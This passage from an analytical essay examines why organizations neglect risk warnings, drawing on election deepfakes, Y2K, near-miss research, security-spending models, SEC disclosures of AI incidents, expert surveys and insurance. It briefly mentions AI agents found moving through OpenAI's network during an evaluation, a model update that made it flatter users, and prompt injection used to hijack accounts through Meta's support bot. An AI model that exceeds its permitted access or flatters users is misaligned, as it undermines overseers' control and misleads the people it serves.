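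OpenAI's earlier, similar decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019 now looks less necessary. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce convincing fake text, but released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and the fears about it were premature. People raised fears of AI-made fakes again, much more loudly, before the 2024 elections.

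### The AI fakes of 2024

Countries with about half the world's population held elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, with elections and AI among its main concerns. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation," but added that he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong.

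The forecasters had some evidence. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary.

The predicted surge of AI-generated election misinformation did not arrive. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found only 16 AI fakes that went viral during Britain's general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified during the major elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases from around the world that Wired had collected.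 Half involved no intent to deceive, such as a candidate using AI to translate a speech. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a photo.

Counting fakes is easier than measuring their effect on votes. The Turing Institute's researchers found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US election, but they attributed this mainly to a lack of data on how voters respond. A few thousand votes can decide a close race, and no study could rule out an effect that small. The studies provide strong evidence that AI fakes were not widespread, but weaker evidence that no single fake changed the outcome of any race.

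The warnings may have prevented the expected flood of election fakes. In February 2024 US regulators declared robocalls with AI-generated voices illegal, and 20 technology companies promised to work against deceptive election content. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. These measures probably stopped some casual fakes, but anyone determined to deceive could download an image or voice generator without such restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan give a better explanation. They argue that AI made little difference because lies were already easy to produce, and misinformation is limited mostly by how many people want to believe it.

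The forecasters therefore predicted the technology correctly but not its consequences. Simon Willison's unfulfilled forecast of a prompt-injection disaster may have the same weakness, since attackers also need a reason to switch from an old method that works to a new one. The 2024 result does not show how better and cheaper fakes will affect later elections.

### The year-2000 bug

Some warnings remain disputed even after the outcome is known, including those about the year 2000 computer problem. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer could read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate an age, a debt or an expiry date. The mechanism was certain, the date was known decades ahead, and anyone could test a system by setting its clock forward, but nobody knew how many of the errors would matter. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe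 global recession at 70%.

American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion fixing the Y2K bug, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some failures were serious for the people affected. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages for months and gave 154 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. But power, banking and air travel kept working, and many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax.

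Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. A programmer who repaired a payroll system in 1998 could not point to the paychecks that would have failed. One way to check whether the repairs were necessary is to look at places that made fewer of them. Italy and Russia had done far less than the United States, and American officials were worried enough about Russia to let nonessential embassy staff leave before January 1, 2000. Both countries came through almost as smoothly. The economist John Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that many organizations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

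The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the countries that spent little benefited from the ones that spent a lot. Microsoft, IBM and other suppliers repaired their products once and sold them everywhere, and countries that started late could copy methods that others had worked out. Russia also depended less on computers. A bank in New York could not wait for things to break before fixing them, since an error there could spread to thousands of other institutions before anyone found it.

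Both sides are probably right about different systems. Repairing the software that banks, utilities and suppliers relied on was worth a great deal, but checking every office printer was not. National totals include both kinds of work, so we can't tell from them how much of the $100 billion was wasted.

### How often a warning has to be right

Even a wasted precaution can have been a sensible one. If prevention costs 2 and averts a loss of 100, acting on *n* warnings costs 2*n*. If a fraction *p* of the warnings are right, acting saves 100*pn*. Acting pays when

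100*pn* > 2*n*, which means *p* > 2/100.

So acting on warnings is worthwhile whenever more than one in 50 is right. An organization could respond to 50 warnings, find that 48 were false alarms, and still benefit overall, although its staff will remember mainly the false alarms.

The 1,000 hypothetical warnings are exactly at this limit. Acting on the 800 that organizations ignored would have cost 1,600 and averted 16 losses of 100, also 1,600. An investigator could find a cheap, sound and neglected warning before every disaster, even though the organizations lost nothing overall by ignoring all 800. If 5% of the ignored warnings had been sound instead of 2%, acting on all of them would have averted losses of 4,000 for the same 1,600, and the criticism would be fair.

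If prevention works only half the time, the limit rises to one correct warning in 25. If the organization would bear only a tenth of the loss, like the company with the security flaw in the earlier example, acting is worthwhile for it only when more than one warning in five is right.

The rule also gives a rough idea of how much damage the year-2000 repairs had to prevent. If serious disruption had a 10% chance without them, spending $100 billion made sense only if the repairs would avert about $1 trillion of damage, roughly a tenth of American economic output in 1999. A better calculation would compare the repairs with fixing systems as they failed, which was the real alternative for many offices.

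The rule is less useful for the largest losses. If a disaster would cost 10 million, a precaution that costs 2 pays for itself even if only one warning in five million is right, and almost any alarming story passes that test. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably, and an organization that acted on every alarming story would soon run out of money.

Investigating each warning cheaply can help more than better estimating what share of warnings are sound. Suppose an investigation costs 0.2 and reliably reveals whether a warning is sound. Investigating all 1,000 warnings costs 200, and acting on the 20 sound ones costs another 40. This averts all 20 disasters for 240, whereas acting on every warning would cost 2,000. Investigating is worthwhile even if only one warning in 490 is sound.

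Beaumont's demonstration was a check of this kind, and Microsoft did not have to pay for it. OpenAI could have run one on the update that made its model flatter users. No comparable check was possible for the election forecasts, because nobody could test in advance how millions of voters would respond to a fake.

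## Experiments, models and company filings on neglected risks

Even when a warning would be easy to investigate, somebody has to recognize it first. Near misses are easy to misread because they show both that something went wrong and that no harm followed. OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue in June 2026 after finding agents moving through its network, and NASA kept flying shuttles after finding damaged O-rings. Two cases can't show whether this response is common, but an experimenter can present many people with the same kind of decision and vary the outcome.

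### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded, escaped failure by luck, or failed, depending on the version of the scenario. The successful and lucky managers got about the same ratings, while the manager whose mission failed got significantly different ones. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not.

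They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Staff who are asked to put a number on a risk may therefore give their manager a sensible answer and still make a reckless decision.

Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable, since surviving a fault is some evidence that the fault is survivable. Suppose engineers think a part gets damaged on 1% of flights. They think such damage has either a 10% or a 50% chance of destroying the vehicle, and consider the two equally likely, so they use the average of 30%. That makes the risk 0.3% per flight. A damaged part then comes back from a flight that landed safely. By Bayes' rule, the safe landing makes the lower figure more likely, and the average falls to about 24%. But the damage also suggests that 1% was too low. If the engineers raise that figure to 10%, the risk per flight becomes 2.4%, eight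 times their first estimate. People who treat a near miss as a success take account of the safe landing but ignore what the damage suggests about how often the fault occurs.

The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling on groups with different levels of expertise. People took fewer precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses and thinks that facts about probability and cost may not be enough to make people act unless they come with an account of how close the harm was. On this view, people are likely to respond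 differently to an incident report worded "no outside systems affected" than to one worded "agents crossed a boundary we thought was closed," even if both are true.

Much of this research uses hypothetical scenarios, in which wrong guesses have no real consequences, and some field evidence conflicts with its findings. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reports a survey of agriculture students in Ireland, 106 of whom had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78% and 91% of those 106 students perceived the risk as high, depending on the hazard. They may have been describing what Dillon calls vulnerable near misses, because a person who narrowly escapes a bull does not think of it as a success. Dillon also cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated for a hurricane that then missed them. The false alarm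 played only a minor role in whether they evacuated for the next hurricane. Staff who have stopped a test because of a false alarm may likewise be more willing to stop the next one than managers fear.

Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions after a near miss. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* reports a survey of 349 nurses in which only 33% correctly identified a near miss, and about half said they rarely or never reported near misses to the official system.

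Management can change this to some extent. The management scholar Peter Madsen studied NASA's records of anomalies from 1989 to 2010. According to Design World, staff recorded near misses better when leaders backed up their talk of safety and stressed the importance of the project. The shuttle Columbia launched during a period when few people were reporting near misses. These are correlations, and other things may change when leadership does.

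Organizations learn more effectively from actual failures than from successes, at least in rocketry. Madsen and Vinit Desai reached this conclusion in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) by using each launch organization's running totals of successes and failures to predict whether its next orbital launch would fail. Organizations also forget the lessons of success sooner, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), which notes that launch failures are highly visible and hard to conceal. Near misses at AI labs are less visible and easier to conceal.

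In studies of this type, luck can look like learning. Suppose a launcher always has a 20% chance of failure but happens to fail five times in its first ten launches. It will probably fail only about twice in the next ten and so appear to have learned from its failures, even though its chance of failure has not changed.

### Hindsight and credit for prevention

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the 1810s, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them which outcome had occurred, and varied which one he presented as true. When he asked how likely each outcome had been, these people gave a higher probability to the one they had been told about, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

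Other researchers have reproduced hindsight bias many times, although a 1991 review by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found the effect small on average. Hindsight bias is a weak defense for a company like Cline, which had received a dated description of the exact flaw.

Hindsight affects who gets blamed for a disaster, and politicians who prevent one rarely get credit. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared US disaster spending with presidential election results. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage, but voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending and not for preparedness spending. A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to wait for a disaster and spend on relief rather than prepare for it.

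The $15 is an average, and the next dollar might save less. The voters may also be more sensible than they seem, since they can see a relief check but can't easily tell a useful levee from a wasteful one. Customers of an AI company have the same difficulty, because they notice when an agent becomes slower or refuses a task but never learn which attack the restriction stopped.

### How much protection is worth buying

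A company also has to decide how much prevention to pay for. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed the standard model in 2002. They found that, under their assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection.

The figure comes from diminishing returns. Let *E* be the yearly loss a firm expects without protection, and suppose that spending *z* reduces it to *E* × e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The firm wants to minimize the remaining loss plus the spending:

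*E* × e^(−*kz*) + *z*

The best point is where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of loss. That gives *z* = ln(*kE*)/*k*, so spending as a share of the expected loss is

*z*/*E* = ln(*kE*)/(*kE*).

The function ln(*x*)/*x* has a maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, when *x* equals e (about 2.72). A firm at that maximum with an expected loss of $1 million spends about $370,000 on protection and still expects to lose another $370,000. Firms spend less when protection is much more effective, because they need less of it, and buy none when it is much less effective, because it isn't worth the money.

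Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two families of curves, one of which has this exponential form. The limit fails when protection is all-or-nothing. A lock that removes the whole risk is worth buying even if it costs 90% of the expected loss, but a partial lock gives no protection. The fix in the worked example at the start cost society 40% of the loss it prevented and was worth having. Retraining a model against prompt injection probably has diminishing returns, whereas cutting off an agent's access to private files is more like the lock.

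The rule also counts only the firm's own expected loss. In the same example, the company's expected loss was $0.5 million a year out of a total of $5 million for everyone, so a manager following the rule would spend at most about $184,000.

### When better AI is used less

Gordon and Loeb treat a firm's vulnerability as given, but Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets it depend on how the firm uses AI. He assumes that firms get the most from a more capable system by giving it more data and more authority, and that their controls have not kept up. Under these assumptions, a breach does more damage when the system is more capable, because attackers can reach more through it.

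The firm in Choi's model chooses *α*, how widely it uses AI, and *d*, how much it spends on security. Its profit is

(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*.

Here *θ* is the AI's capability, *μ* is how ready the organization is to use it, and *λ* is how costly a breach would be. The first term is the benefit of using AI, and the second is the growing trouble of fitting it into more of the business. The third is the chance of a breach, which falls as *d* rises, multiplied by the damage. When *λθ* is above 1, the best level of security spending is *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1). Substituting this back into the profit gives the best level of use:

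*α* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*).

The benefit of AI grows in proportion to its capability, *θ*, while the security burden grows with the square root of *θ*, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. As long as *θ* is smaller than *λ*, the burden grows faster than the benefit, so a rational firm responds to better AI by using it less.

Choi illustrates this with IBM's 2024 figures for average breach costs, setting *λ* to 1 for the global average of $4.88 million and *μ* to 2 for every industry.

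| Capability *θ* | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best level of use in retail (*λ* = 0.71) | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Best level of use in healthcare (*λ* = 2) | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.68 |

A retailer uses more AI at every step, but a hospital that upgrades from 0.5 to 2 cuts its use by a third. The value the hospital gets from AI falls by more than half, so it would do better to keep the old system.

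The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real hospitals. Choi chose the scale that puts the average industry exactly at the threshold, and he notes that nobody has the data to measure how much authority firms give to more capable systems. The result also no longer holds if a firm can make its AI more capable without giving it more access, which is what security agencies recommend.

Choi's model predicts caution where breaches are expensive, yet vendors have released agents with broad access to mail and files, and many users have switched off the agents' permission checks. One explanation is that much of the loss falls on outsiders. For a financial firm at capability 2, Choi puts the level of AI use that is best for the firm at 1.84. If outsiders lose as much from a breach as the firm does, a regulator who could control only how widely the firm used AI would set the level at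 0.26. The model leaves out competition, and Choi acknowledges that rivals could push a firm into an upgrade it would otherwise reject. Lab leaders describe much the same pressure from their own competitors.

### Controls inside firms

Survey evidence suggests that Choi's assumption about weak controls is realistic. He cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed and only 22% applied their access-control frameworks consistently. The answers are self-reported, and people who answer questions about agent security may be unusually worried about it. Still, security teams have little reason to exaggerate their own failings, and even if the figures are much too high, many firms would still lack basic limits.

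Choi also cites a more striking but less informative figure from IBM, which found in 2025 that 97% of organizations that had reported an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. This can't show that missing controls cause incidents without the same figure for organizations that had no incident. If 97% of those organizations also lacked the controls, the data would show no link between missing controls and incidents.

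Even a firm with good rules may not know what its employees are doing. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of the 27 described staff using AI tools that the organization had not approved; the other operator had blocked such tools early. Some estimated that 80 or 90% of employees used them, and one said that anyone who denied it was "probably dreaming." Administrators with special access to the systems used them too, and one participant admitted using one to prepare a technical report.

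The sample is small, and senior managers can only guess at what other people do on their phones. They reported people typing into public chatbots. None described AI agents running equipment or a major incident. But the managers knew about the practice, so it did not continue because they were unaware of it.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must warn investors about important risks, so their filings show which risks they were willing to acknowledge and when. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 18,229 filings by 328 companies with 9,001 AI incidents that public databases recorded between 2016 and September 2026. They sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.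 AI models did most of the sorting, and their classifications closely matched a human's on samples of 100.

| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | 845 | 99 |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company never mentioned in its filings. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. SEC rules require a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a company may never have to disclose a harm that costs it nothing.

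Differences in how much companies disclose do not fully explain this gap. Before the incidents, Alphabet alone had disclosed the risk types of 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. The 2% figure for social harms depends on how finely the risks are sorted. With seven broad categories instead of 24, a warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as a warning about damage to public information, and the share of social harms that companies had not warned about falls from 98% to 58%. The share for system failures stays at 33%.

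Disclosure has improved quickly. Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026. Their own accidents seem to have contributed little to this improvement. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions when a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Nearly all of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, when AI was widely discussed. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise a warning to mention what had happened, and companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents.

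Meta's filings show how little readers may learn about a company's AI failures. In its annual report of January 29, 2026, Meta told investors that its AI work "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities that are not fully mitigated," and named prompt injection as one of them. On April 17, hackers began using Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts, though this did not become widely known until around the start of June. In its next quarterly report, on April 30, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced." The revised passage did not mention the bot or the stolen accounts, and it does not establish that they were the reason for the change.

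The study has important limitations. Its sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither filed such reports, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The databases depend on news coverage, which overrepresents large English-speaking companies. The matching was also loose, since a sentence as general as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count as a warning.

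### Does disclosure lead to repairs?

Allmendinger and colleagues cite two encouraging studies. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an outside audit published them. In both cases, readers got specific figures they could compare between companies or over time. Investors can't make such comparisons with a general warning, and no one can hold a manager to it the next year.

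Tesla is the clearest counterexample. It had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, the highest share of any large company in the study. In February 2016, three months before the fatal crash in Williston, it first warned investors that drivers might rely too much on its systems or use them unsafely. The Autopilot recall came almost eight years after that warning, so recognizing the risk early and disclosing it to investors did not lead to prompt protection for people who shared the road with Tesla's cars.

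Disclosing a risk can reduce how much a company loses from an accident. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk. Investors may have priced in the risk beforehand, but the company then has less to lose when the accident happens. Careful wording also reduces legal risk. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of user data as a possibility when it had already happened. A company can address that legal risk by changing "may" to "have" in its filings, without changing the product.

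Earlier research on cybersecurity found a similar problem. Companies that warned of security risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, so the warnings were informative. The connection weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed.

This evidence does not prove that companies disclose risks instead of fixing them. A company that lists a risk in a filing may also assign someone to manage it and set aside a budget, which outsiders would not see. But the repairs that Allmendinger and colleagues describe followed pressures other than disclosure. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Facebook shut down face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

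### What 272 experts expect

Filings record the risks that companies face. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the risks to everyone. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated the same 24 types of risk over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

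If organizations carry on as they are, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, according to the experts' average estimates. For dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons, the estimate was 21.5%. The experts thought practical, cost-effective precautions by companies and governments would lower that to 12%. For competition between developers, they thought the same kind of precautions would lower the chance from about 17% to 7%.

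The probabilities are based on a broad definition of catastrophe that includes either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so the botnet that Amodei described would qualify without killing anyone. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The risk categories also overlap, and Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities as if the risks were independent. Doing so for 18 risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18). The experts rated only risks in their own fields, which they may have chosen because they already thought those fields were important.

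The answers about responsibility are probably more dependable, because they don't require anyone to estimate a rare event. On a five-point scale, the experts mostly rated users and other affected people 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but affected people only 2 or 3 for responsibility. They gave governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 for responsibility, and usually gave the developers a 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues call the mismatch a moral hazard, meaning that those who could prevent the harm would not bear most of it. The mismatch is only partial, because the developers' vulnerability ratings show that they are still exposed to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

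The experts agreed much less about which risks should come first than about who should act. When they chose their three greatest concerns, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. An executive following their advice would therefore not know which risk to address first.

### Insurers

Insurance could correct some of these incentives, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to charge careless customers more. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

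Insurers have good reason to be wary of flaws that many customers share. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect around 100 claims a year, usually between 80 and 120. If all the firms use the same model and one flaw can hit them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average yearly cost is $100 million in both cases, but a single $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

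An insurance exclusion leaves the firm to bear the loss itself, which should make a well-informed firm more careful. It also removes the insurer's inspections and the premium discount that a safer firm might have earned. If the damage exceeds the firm's assets, the firm can lose only those assets, and its victims bear the rest.
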